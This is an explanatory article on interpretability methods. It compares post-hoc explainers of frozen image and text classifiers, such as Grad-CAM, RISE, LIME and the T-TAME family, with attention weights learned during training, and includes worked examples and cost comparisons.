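# Post-hoc explanation of frozen models compared with attention learned during training

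## What is explained, and what the two approaches change

Post-hoc explanation and built-in attention are two ways of finding out which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's prediction. A post-hoc method explains a network that has already been trained, without changing it. Built-in attention is a component of the network that learns during training to weight some parts of the input, or of the features computed from it, more heavily than others. People then read those weights as the explanation. Both approaches tend to produce similar pictures, such as a heat map over a photograph or a sentence with some words highlighted, but the pictures usually describe two different networks.

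### Weights, freezing and explanation maps

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers to one another. As Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of each connection is called a weight, and training adjusts the weights, example after example, to reduce the network's mistakes. Designers choose the architecture, meaning the layers and how they connect, while training sets the weights, which determine what a given architecture does with an input. Two networks with the same architecture and name can therefore be different models. NTIA's *Glossary*, a list of definitions from the US telecommunications agency, treats the weights of a pretrained model, an intermediate checkpoint and a fine-tuned model as different types, even though all three may fit one architecture.

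Freezing a network means holding all its weights fixed while computing or training something else. A frozen model behaves the same before and after it is explained, so the explanation at least concerns the model that people are using. A retrained model has been trained further or trained again, with or without a change of architecture, and its weights differ from the original's. It may be just as accurate as the original without working in the same way. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that two models of indistinguishable accuracy can yield contradictory explanations for the same input.

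An explanation map, also known as a saliency map, scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to the prediction. *T-TAME* (Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris, 2024) shows one for a photograph of a Siamese cat. The classifier, a network called ViT-B-16, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and labels this one correctly. It takes in the image as a grid of 196 square patches, and the map gives each patch a score between 0 and 1. The high scores fall mainly on the cat's head. The map is meant to show what this classifier relied on, so it need not cover the whole cat, as the output of a program for outlining objects should.

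Such a map is specific to one image and one class. When VGG-16, an older network, misclassified a photograph of a lighthouse as a sundial, the map for "sundial" was strongest on the lighthouse's roof. Ntrougkas and colleagues suggest that the roof may resemble a sundial, but this is their interpretation, since the map shows only the location and doesn't explain why it matters.

Text works the same way, with words or fragments of words (tokens) in place of patches. *Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (Phillips, Goh and Hodas, 2019) explains a network that judges whether a film review is positive or negative, and prints words with higher scores in larger type. In one negative review, the large type covers "rendered terrible performances" and continues into the next sentence, which calls the show flat. In a positive review, the name "Harrison", as in Harrison Ford, scores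 highly. Few readers would count an actor's name as praise, but the network may have learned that the name tends to appear in favourable reviews, though the map cannot show whether it did.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's "plausibility", which is how convincing it is to people, from its "faithfulness", which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The two film reviews illustrate the difference. A high score on "terrible" is plausible whatever the network did with the word, while a high score on "Harrison" looks odd but may be perfectly faithful. To show the danger of confusing the two properties, the paper describes a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation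 for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to distrust it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Researchers mostly intervene instead, for example with a masking test, which hides or reveals the parts of an input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how the model's output changes. But a photograph with a black rectangle in it is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because of the rectangle rather than what it hides.

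Madsen and colleagues build both concerns into their definition. An explanation is faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when the input or the model's internal features are changed in specified ways, and if the model's training prepared it for changes of that kind. Under this definition, a claim that a map is faithful is incomplete unless it names the model. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong on some input, and every method would fail a yes-or-no test.

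### Three things called attention

The word "weight" has two meanings here. A network's weights are learned during training and stay fixed in a frozen model. Explanations use attention weights, which the network computes anew for each input, so even a frozen model produces different attention weights for a cat than for a lighthouse.

Sometimes attention means a module trained together with the classifier. *Learn To Pay Attention* (Jetley, Lord and colleagues, 2018) alters standard image classifiers so that the final step receives only a weighted average of features from different places in the image, and those weights form the map. *Attention Branch Network* (Fukui, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2018) adds a side branch that produces a map and uses it to strengthen or weaken the features. Both designs train the classifier and the attention module together to classify images correctly. *Attention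 Branch Network* has one classification objective at the side branch and another at the final output. Neither design's objective includes a term for whether the map is a good explanation. The map describes the new network, including the attention module. Both are attention models, meaning models whose built-in attention weights serve as their explanation.

On a diagram, a trained explainer can look much like attention learned during training. T-TAME (Transformer-compatible Trainable Attention Mechanism for Explanations) attaches an attention mechanism to a finished classifier and trains only that mechanism, leaving the classifier's weights frozen. The mechanism learns, roughly, to produce a small map that keeps the classifier confident in its original choice of class when the map masks the image. The training target is the classifier's own choice, right or wrong, rather than the correct label,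 because the map is meant to describe the classifier. Phillips and colleagues had already trained a secondary network on a frozen one in this way. Post-hoc explanation can thus involve a lot of training, as long as the model being explained doesn't change. Because the explainer is a separate network, it may capture the frozen model's behaviour well or badly, so tests are needed to check it.

*Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026), a paper on classifiers for digitised microscope slides, trains a selector to pick out a small set of image tiles that supports a frozen classifier's decision. It contrasts this with ReaMIL, which trains the selector and classifier together after a warm-up period. The selector on the frozen classifier shows whether a few tiles are enough for an existing model, whereas joint training produces a new classifier shaped to work from few tiles.

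The transformer, the architecture behind most of today's general-purpose AI models, uses self-attention. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a self-attention layer turns each item in a sequence, such as a token or an image patch, into a weighted sum of all the items. The whole network trains together on its ordinary task, such as predicting the next token or naming the object in a photograph. Self-attention is fully built in, but it is there to make the network work, and explanation is a secondary use. Reading the attention weights does not alter the trained model, so the map at least comes from the model being explained.

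It may not describe that model well, however. Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2025), in *P-TAME*, a successor to T-TAME, say that their trained maps are unrelated to a vision transformer's attention maps, which they regard as a by-product of unclear value as explanations. One reason for doubt is that transformer layers repeatedly mix information between positions. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), it is unclear whether the features at a given position in the later layers still represent the word that began there. A high attention weight on that position may therefore reveal little about the word. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attention is now often treated as a visualisation aid rather than a definitive explanation.

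Some methods combine these kinds of attention. *Learning to Explain* (2026) trains an explainer to turn a transformer's attention patterns into a score for each token, using human rationales (the passages that people marked as reasons for a label) as the training target. Agreement with these rationales measures plausibility, and an explainer could match them well while misdescribing the model.

### A different classifier

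Like T-TAME, the networks of Jetley et al. and Fukui et al. use an attention mechanism to produce maps from several sets of features. Ntrougkas et al. rule out a direct comparison with T-TAME because those maps explain "a different, concurrently-trained classifier" rather than one that was already trained.

Suppose a hospital has used an image classifier for a year and wants to know why it flagged a certain scan. To apply Fukui and colleagues' method, engineers would divide the network at some layer, insert the attention branch and train the resulting network. They might get a more accurate classifier and a good account of how it works, but they would not have an explanation of the original decision, which a different set of weights produced. Five years before T-TAME, Phillips and colleagues also pointed out that attention cannot explain the decisions of a pretrained model that never had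 an attention mechanism. The new network may rely on much the same things as the old one, but showing this would require separate evidence.

The remark is correct, but it applies to only one of the two questions a comparison can address, namely which map best describes a given model. Answering that question requires using the same model for every map. Researchers can do this with a trained attention model by freezing it, applying a post-hoc method to it, and testing both the post-hoc map and the attention map against that network. They cannot score an attention map on one network and a post-hoc map on another and conclude that the higher-scoring method is more faithful, because the two networks may react differently to masking. Checking which map outlines the object better, a test that Jetley and colleagues apply to their own maps, does not answer the question either. A classifier might recognise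 boats by the water around them, in which case a faithful map should highlight the water.

The other question is which model, together with its explanation, is better to use. This comparison allows the networks to differ and considers how accurate each one is, how faithful its explanation is to its workings, what resources the two require, and whether they help the people who rely on them. Much of the argument between the two camps is about this question. Ntrougkas and colleagues favour post-hoc methods because users can choose a top-performing existing classifier and explain it afterwards. Madsen and colleagues want to build explanations into training, though more through masking and human-readable concepts than through attention weights, because they argue that ordinary training does nothing to make a network's internals interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting in advance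 that a model is "inherently interpretable", a claim that has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc explanation.

An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would distrust predictions explained by punctuation, but every explanation would be false. The available options also depend on who needs the explanation. A team that has yet to build its system can choose the model and the explanation method together, while an auditor who has to account for a past decision can work only with the model that made it.

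## How a trained model is explained without changing its weights

An auditor with only the original model can examine its internal computations on an image, or alter the image and observe how the output changes. Grad-CAM examines the internal computations, so it needs access to the network's features and gradients. RISE and LIME alter the image and need only the model's output scores. Trained explainers do most of their computation in advance, during training, and then produce a map for a new image almost immediately.

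### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network turns a photograph into a stack of feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid of numbers that shows where a learned pattern, such as fur or a wheel, occurs in the image. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses this layer because its features are abstract enough to correspond to parts of objects but still keep their positions, which later layers lose.

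To explain the class "tiger cat", Grad-CAM has to find out how much each feature map matters to that class. It uses gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if one number in a feature map rose slightly, and the network can compute all of them by working backwards from its output. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust weights, but here the weights stay as they are. Averaging the gradients over all cells of a feature map gives that map a single channel weight:

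$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}}{Z}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score for class $c$ before the final step that turns scores into probabilities, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of cells, 196 for VGG-16. The explanation map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero (the operation called ReLU):

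$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, one for stripes with a channel weight of 0.5 and one for grass with a weight of −0.2. A cell with a stripe value of 4 and a grass value of 1 gets 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. A cell with values of 0.5 and 3 gets 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative values to zero because those places probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted other objects too.

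The procedure takes one forward pass and a partial backward pass. It works on existing networks without modification, whereas its predecessor, CAM, required a particular architecture. Its drawback is that a gradient describes only the effect of a very small change. If a unit inside the network has saturated, slightly more or less input no longer alters its output, so its gradient is close to zero even if removing the unit would ruin the prediction. Ntrougkas and colleagues count saturation and noise as the main weaknesses of gradient methods.

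### RISE and LIME

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides random parts of an image thousands of times and credits each pixel with the scores that the model gave while the pixel was visible. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected score over all masks that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\right]$$

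The image is $I$, the mask is $M$, the sign $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and $f$ is the model's score for the class. Nobody can try every mask, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random, multiplies each mask by the score of the masked image, adds up the results and corrects for how often each pixel was visible:

$$S(\lambda)\approx\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}M_i(\lambda)\,f(I\odot M_i)}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]}$$

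*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a pixel's RISE score as the model's mean prediction when that pixel is included. This description is exact only for masks made entirely of zeros and ones, and RISE's masks have soft edges.

Only the differences within a RISE map are informative, as a small example shows. Suppose a photograph consists of a cat's head and some grass. The model scores "cat" at 0.90 when both are visible, 0.80 with only the head, 0.10 with only the grass and 0.05 with neither. If the four masks are equally likely, the head's value in the map is the average of 0.90 and 0.80, which is 0.85, and the grass's value is the average of 0.90 and 0.10, which is 0.50. The grass barely changes the model's score, yet its value is more than half the head's because one of the two masks that show the grass also shows the head.

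Hiding each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image independently would create an enormous number of possible masks, and the resulting speckled images can make a classifier's scores jump erratically. For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw a small grid of zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the image and shift it by a random amount. Even a 7 by 7 grid allows about 560 trillion masks. In the comparisons by Ntrougkas and colleagues, RISE sampled 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, and each mask required a forward pass. RISE works on any model that outputs a score. When ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" covered the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep.

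LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also changes the input, but it fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, recommend treating the model as a black box because designers can then choose any model and any form of explanation. LIME first divides a photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels; for a text, it can use words. It then makes many copies of the photograph with random patches blanked out and runs the model on each copy. Next, it fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the patches that remain, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. LIME uses each patch's coefficient in this formula as the measure of its importance.

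With equal weights for the four versions of the cat photograph, the best linear formula is 0.0375 + 0.775 × head + 0.075 × grass. LIME therefore gives the grass only 0.075, whereas RISE gave it 0.50. The formula misses each true score by 0.0125, because head and grass together add slightly more than they do separately. The error can be much larger for a model that recognises a bus only when both wheels and windows are visible, because no linear formula can reproduce that rule. Petsiuk and colleagues accept that LIME's approximation is fairly good close to the input it explains, but warn that a linear formula may not faithfully represent a sufficiently complex model.

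LIME needs one forward pass for each altered copy of the image, and the user decides how many copies to make. With 50 superpixels, the linear formula it fits has 51 coefficients, so an ordinary fit needs at least 51 copies and in practice many more. LIME also cannot distinguish between pixels in the same superpixel, and smaller superpixels mean more coefficients and more passes.

### From L-CAM to T-TAME

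Grad-CAM computes new channel weights for every image. L-CAM learns them once for each class. Gkartzonika, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022), in *Learning visual explanations for DCNN-based image classifiers using an attention mechanism*, attach a small attention mechanism to the last convolutional layer of a frozen network, which computes the map for class $y$ as

$$L^{(y)}=\sum_k w_k^{(y)}A^k+b^{(y)}$$

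For VGG-16, which has 512 feature maps and 1,000 classes, L-CAM learns only 512,000 weights and 1,000 offsets. During training, L-CAM-Fm uses the explanation map to mask the feature maps, while L-CAM-Img uses it to mask the image. Both versions learn maps that let the frozen classifier keep its original prediction after masking. Masking the image generally gave better results.

L-CAM can reveal patterns in a frozen model's classifications that its accuracy doesn't show. For the class "rugby ball", L-CAM's maps mostly highlighted the players and pitch, and VGG-16 misclassified photographs of a ball without them. For "soup bowl", the classifier had learned to associate the class with bowls that contained food.

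Ntrougkas, Gkalelis and Mezaris (2022) objected that the last layer may not contain all the information a network uses, so they built *TAME*, an explainer that draws on several layers. TAME works only for convolutional networks, but T-TAME extends the design to vision transformers.

T-TAME takes feature maps from three layers of the frozen classifier. These are the last three pooling layers of VGG-16, the last three stages of ResNet-50 or the last three encoder blocks of ViT-B-16. Each ViT-B-16 encoder block outputs 768 numbers for each of the 196 image patches and another 768 for a "class token" that gathers information for the final decision. An adapter drops the class token, which has no position in the image, and arranges the patch features in a 14 by 14 grid.

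Each set of features then passes through its own feature branch. The branch starts with a 1×1 convolution, which replaces the 768 numbers at each position with 768 weighted sums of those same numbers. It then standardises the results, adds the original features back in, sets negative values to zero and, where the grids differ in size, enlarges the smaller ones to match the largest. The fusion module stacks the three outputs, giving 2,304 numbers per position for ViT-B-16. Another 1×1 convolution reduces these to 1,000, one for each class, and a sigmoid function maps each to a value between 0 and 1. This produces one explanation map per class, and the map for the predicted class is the explanation.

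T-TAME's explainer for ViT-B-16 has about 4 million weights, compared with about 86 million in the classifier. It never compares one patch with another, so information about the whole image has to come from the frozen features. But some of those features may play no part in the decision. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), which explains the same classifier in another way, leaves out the patch features from the classifier's last block because the final layer never uses them. T-TAME includes that block, so the link between its maps and the decision comes from training, which uses the frozen classifier's response to the masked image.

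### Training through a frozen model

For each training image, T-TAME runs the frozen classifier to obtain the image's features and predicted class. The explainer computes the map for that class, enlarges it and multiplies the image by it. The classifier then processes the masked image. Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the classifier's prediction for the masked image departs from its original prediction.

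To reduce the loss, training needs to know how each explainer weight $\theta$ affects it, and that effect runs through the frozen classifier. If $m$ is the map and $x'$ the masked image, the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial m}\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta}$$

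for the part of the loss that depends on the classifier's output. The factor $\partial f/\partial x'$ describes how that output responds to changes in the pixels. It depends on the classifier's weights, so the backward calculation has to pass through all of the classifier's layers. The update that follows changes only $\theta$. Freezing a network prevents updates to its weights but leaves its gradients available, a point that Gkartzonika and colleagues also make about L-CAM.

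A T-TAME map depends partly on how the classifier reacts to the colour that fills the hidden areas. Image classifiers usually receive standardised pixels, with the average colour of the training images subtracted. For convolutional networks, T-TAME masks the image before standardising it, so hidden areas become black. For transformers, it reverses the order, and hidden areas take on the average colour. When Ntrougkas and colleagues used the transformer order on ResNet-50, the average drop in confidence with half the pixels visible rose from 28% to 74%.

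### Why a mask of all ones would win

With the settings that Ntrougkas and colleagues chose by experiment, T-TAME's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=1.5\cdot\mathrm{CE}+2\cdot(\mathrm{Area}+0.005\cdot\mathrm{Roughness})$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier, given the masked image, assigns to the class it originally predicted. Area is the average of the map's values, each raised to the power 0.3. Roughness is half the average squared difference between neighbouring cells.

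Suppose the classifier gives "Siamese cat" a probability of 0.80 on the full photograph. The probability is 0.70 when only a 7 by 7 block of cells over the head (a quarter of the 14 by 14 map) is visible, and 0.001 when everything is hidden. These probabilities give the following losses.

| Map | Probability | 1.5 × CE | 2 × Area | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ones (nothing hidden) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
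| Block over the head | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 1.04 |
| All zeros (everything hidden) | 0.001 | 10.36 | 0.00 | 10.36 |

The map of all ones has a lower cross-entropy than the block, 0.33 against 0.54, although it contains no information about the image. Adding the area penalty gives the block the lower total loss, while the cross-entropy keeps the explainer from hiding everything. Because the area penalty raises each value to the power of 0.3, a cell at 0.1 adds half as much as a cell at 1, so a faint map covering the whole image also gets a large penalty. Roughness adds less than 0.001 to the block's loss, but it would add more for a scattered map. T-TAME also applies the penalties to the maps of some randomly chosen classes, which this example leaves out.

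Ntrougkas and colleagues call the unmasked image the trivial solution. It may not have the lowest possible cross-entropy, because hiding a distracting background can raise the classifier's confidence, as T-TAME's maps did for half of the test images on VGG-16. But leaving an image unmasked is always possible and requires no knowledge of the classifier. The penalties also helped L-CAM. When Gkartzonika and colleagues trained L-CAM-Img on cross-entropy alone, the average drop in VGG-16's confidence under its masks rose from 13% to 18%.

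### P-TAME, and what a new version of the model costs

P-TAME keeps T-TAME's attention mechanism but gives it features from a small auxiliary classifier, ResNet-18, which processes the image alongside the explained model. The weights of both networks stay frozen. The explainer can therefore have the same structure for any explained model, and its maps are finer, with 3,136 cells against 196 for T-TAME on ViT-B-16. Ntrougkas and colleagues argue that ResNet-18 only supplies well-structured features and that the trained attention mechanism reflects the explained model's reasoning. The maps still depend on the quality of those features, and they ranked the pixels less well when the auxiliary network had been trained on only 10 classes and 1% of the images.

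Training P-TAME requires passing gradients through the explained model, as in the formula above. Ntrougkas and colleagues describe the method as model-agnostic, requiring only the explained model's inputs and predictions, but this is accurate only after the explainer has been trained. Someone who can only submit images and read scores could use RISE or LIME, but could not train P-TAME in this way.

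| Method | Work per explained image | Access needed | Prior training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward and 1 partial backward pass | Features and gradients | None |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes | Scores | None |
| LIME | 1 forward pass per altered copy | Scores | None |
| L-CAM, TAME, T-TAME | 1 forward pass | Features; gradients during training | Several runs through the training images |
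| P-TAME | 1 forward pass, plus 1 of ResNet-18 | Scores; gradients during training | 1 run through the training images |

Training accounts for a large part of P-TAME's computation. It uses each of 1,281,167 images once, with two forward passes and one backward pass through the explained model per image. If a backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, training is equivalent to some 5.1 million forward passes, enough for about 640 RISE maps at 8,000 passes each. Ntrougkas and colleagues also made 20 trial runs to choose the settings, which brings the total to the equivalent of about 13,000 RISE maps. A trained explainer therefore suits a service that constantly explains predictions better than an auditor examining one disputed decision.

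Explainers that are trained for a particular model, such as L-CAM and P-TAME, must be trained again for each new version of it. L-CAM's weights depend on what each feature map responds to, and a map that responded to fur may respond to something else after the model is retrained. An outdated P-TAME explainer would be harder to notice. Its features come from ResNet-18, so it would still produce clean-looking maps, but they would describe the old model, and the new model would influence them only through the class it predicts. Grad-CAM, RISE and LIME avoid this problem because they run the current model for every explanation.

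### Answers hidden in the mask

A network that learns to produce masks can also learn to recognise the object and encode its class in the mask's shape. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with L2X, a method that jointly trains a selector network to choose a few pixels of an image and a predictor network to name the class from those pixels alone. On MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

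One pixel of a handwritten digit reveals very little about which digit it is. But the selector sees the whole image, so it can classify the digit as a 7 and select a pixel whose position stands for 7. The predictor learns this code because the two networks train together. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to the joint training task selects at most one feature. MNIST meets the second condition, with 784 pixels and 10 classes.

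Joint training can also lead the selector to omit a feature that determines which others matter. In one example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. The selector can choose the scan or the X-ray and omit the troponin result, because the choice already reveals that result. In artificial data with a feature of this kind, L2X selected it in as few as 24% of cases.

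The remedy is to train the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half. These masks don't depend on the image, so they contain no code for the predictor to learn. EVAL-X uses such a predictor as a test. Given only the single pixels that L2X selected, it scored 11.4%, close to guessing. REAL-X, a new explainer, uses such a predictor to train the selector to choose pixels that are informative in themselves. Its selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X, and in the artificial data it selected the deciding feature every time. Two radiologists who compared four methods on 50 chest X-rays also preferred REAL-X by a wide margin. They judged whether the selected areas were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart, so their preference shows that the selections were useful to experts but is little evidence of what the predictor relied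 on.

The proof does not apply directly to T-TAME, because it requires a predictor that adapts to the selector, and T-TAME's classifier is frozen and cannot learn a code. Jethani and colleagues raise a separate objection to explainers of this type: masked images are out-of-distribution inputs for the frozen model. The two problems can occur together. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that an oval piece of image on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. An explainer trained to preserve the prediction "balloon" could probably lower its training loss by cutting an oval window, whatever the window contained. Coarse maps and a roughness penalty make this less likely but don't rule it out.

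The training target can affect whether an explainer only explains a frozen model's prediction or also helps make it. Phillips and colleagues judged their masks by how accurate the frozen network remained. When the network predicted how well chemicals dissolve, its error was slightly smaller with masked inputs than with full ones (0.831 against 0.846). The difference may be due to chance, or the mask may have removed distractions, but the explainer may also have been doing some of the predicting. T-TAME's training encourages this less because the target is the classifier's own choice, even when that choice is wrong.

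To apply the remedy to an existing classifier, one could train a stand-in on randomly masked images until it reproduces the frozen classifier's outputs, and then train the explainer against the stand-in. However, the stand-in would be a different network, so one would need separate evidence that it agrees with the original.

### Explainers that differ between training runs

Recent trained explainers go beyond heat maps to identify parts that recur across images. EPIC, presented at AAAI 2026, explains pretrained classifiers through prototypes, but according to Tredowicz and colleagues it applies only to networks that end in a pooling step and a single linear layer, which excludes ViT-B-16. Their method, AtomEx, sorts small areas of an image into groups such as bus windows, yellow panels and wheels. A second network takes only the maps of these groups as input and learns to reproduce the frozen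 classifier's yes-or-no decision for one class. A scorecard then replaces that network. An image needs 5 points to be classified as a school bus. In the examples, a bus scored 14 and an ambulance scored 2 for its wheels.

Tredowicz and colleagues trained the explainer three times for each of several classes, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They then compared the regions that counted as evidence for the class. They scored each pair of regions by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover, so identical regions score 1. The average was 0.55 for "beagle" and 0.75 for "school bus", while regions taken from different images scored only 0.16 and 0.17. Two regions of equal size share about 71% of their area at a score of 0.55 and about 86% at 0.75.

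The frozen classifier was the same every time, so the remaining differences come from the explainer. A user who receives one map therefore sees only one of several possible answers. This does not prove that any one map is wrong, since a beagle's ears and its muzzle might each be enough for the prediction. The differences do not show up in accuracy, where the three explainers for "beagle" all matched the classifier's decisions 98.8% to 99.5% of the time. The published results for T-TAME do not include a comparable spread across seeds, so the stability of its maps is unknown.

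Agreement between the explainer and the classifier on ordinary photographs is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Tredowicz and colleagues replaced groups of pixels with pixels from other images, the explainer followed only 2% to 4% of the resulting changes in the classifier's decision. In a user study, participants who had studied the scorecards correctly predicted the classifier's answer for 60.4% of the photographs. When the scorecard disagreed with the classifier, they were right only 30% of the time because they followed the scorecard.

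AtomEx needs a separate fit for each class. Each fit takes 10 to 25 minutes on a shared GPU once the features are stored, so covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take roughly 170 to 420 hours. T-TAME trains one explainer for all the classes.

### Randomisation checks

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checking whether its saliency maps changed. Some methods failed the test and still produced acceptable-looking maps for networks that had lost everything they had learned.

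Ntrougkas and colleagues applied the test to T-TAME on ViT-B-16, randomising layers from the output back to the input. The map for their example image changed markedly after they randomised the final layer and again after the fifth encoder block, and by the end it looked little like the original. In a second check, they left the classifier unchanged and randomised the explainer, and the resulting map resembled noise. They judged both results by eye.

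The outcome rules out an explainer that only traces object outlines regardless of the classifier. It is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because T-TAME's design almost guarantees this result. The explainer takes its features from the last three encoder blocks. Randomising only the final layer leaves those features unchanged, so unless the explainer is retrained, all 1,000 maps stay the same and the displayed map can change only if the classifier predicts a different class. Once the encoder blocks are also randomised, the explainer receives meaningless input, and its map would lose its structure whether or not it had been faithful before.

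For P-TAME, Ntrougkas and colleagues measured the change with an index of structural similarity between images, which dropped sharply as soon as they began to randomise ResNet-50. The meaning of this drop also depends on whether the explainer is retrained from scratch at each step. If it is not, its features still come from an intact ResNet-18, and the drop reflects only a different choice of class. A harder test would start from a classifier with a known quirk, such as one trained to label any picture with a red dot in the corner as a fox. A new explainer trained on that classifier should give the dot its highest scores.

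## How attention is trained as part of a model

A network with built-in attention computes its attention weights as part of every prediction, so it needs no separate explainer. The layers that produce these weights are trained together with the layers that use them.

### A weighted average

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, set out the mechanism for a text classifier with one attention layer. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and computes two vectors from it, a key and a value. The key helps determine how much weight the token receives, and the value is what the token contributes to the result. A third vector, the query, comes from a classification token that the designers add to every text. The score $s_t$ measures how well the key $k_t$ of token $t$ matches the query $q$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive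 weights that add up to 1, and the output $z$ is the average of the values $v_t$ under those weights:

$$s_t=\frac{q^\top k_t}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad z=\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors. A final linear layer turns $z$ into a prediction, and the weights $\alpha_t$ form the explanation map.

Suppose a classifier judges whether a review is positive, and the review is "a dull film". For simplicity, each value is a single number, and values above zero make a prediction of "positive" more likely.

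| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 2 | 0.67 | −2 | −1.33 |
| film | 1 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to −1.23, which corresponds to a probability of 0.23 for "positive". The map contains only the attention weights, so if the value of "dull" were +2, the map would be the same but the probability would be 0.81.

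Some designs compute the scores differently. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (Kitada, 2023) describes recurrent classifiers, which read a text word by word. Many of them use additive attention, where a small learned layer computes $s_t=w^\top\tanh(W_1k_t+W_2q)$, and the softmax and the average stay the same. In a recurrent network, the features at each word already carry information from the words before it, so a high weight on "film" might partly reflect an earlier "dull".

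### One loss for all the weights

During training, the network's only guide is the task loss, which is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derived how this loss changes with each part of a single attention head. For one query, their result is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t}=\alpha_t\,(b_t-\bar b),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_t}=\alpha_t\,\delta,\qquad b_t=\delta^\top v_t$$

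where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output $z$, and $\bar b$ is the average of the $b_t$ under the attention weights. Training moves every quantity against its gradient. A token's score therefore rises when its value lowers the loss more than the average value does.

If the correct label for "a dull film" is "negative", $\delta$ is 0.23, the probability that the network assigned to "positive". The score gradients are 0.03 for "a", −0.12 for "dull" and 0.09 for "film", so training raises the score of "dull" and lowers the other two. The value gradients are 0.02, 0.15 and 0.06, so the value of "dull" moves the most. If training could adjust scores and values directly, one step of size 1 would raise the weight of "dull" from 0.67 to 0.71, move its value from −2 to −2.15 and lower the probability of "positive" to 0.19. Real training uses the same gradients to adjust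 the matrices that compute scores and values for every text.

Changes to the attention weights and the values reinforce each other, because tokens with more useful values gain weight, and the values of tokens with more weight adapt faster. Agarwal and colleagues report that attention often settles early while the values continue to change. Their experiments used small artificial tasks, although *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) derives the same rule for the scores in a different way. The rest of the network therefore adapts to its attention weights, so removing the attention module after training would not recover the network that would have developed without it.

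The loss contains no term for explanation. A weight of 0.67 with a value of −2 contributes about −1.33 to the prediction, and so does a weight of 0.5 with a value of −2.66. This contribution therefore doesn't lead training to favor either pair, though the two weights would look different on an attention map. Experiments are needed to determine whether the weights that training produces are faithful.

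Designers can add a loss term for the attention map, but they must then decide what the map should look like. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) fine-tunes a vision transformer with an extra loss that trains its attention to be closer to human attention. This makes the maps more plausible by design, and the result is a retrained model.

### Image classifiers that work from attention maps

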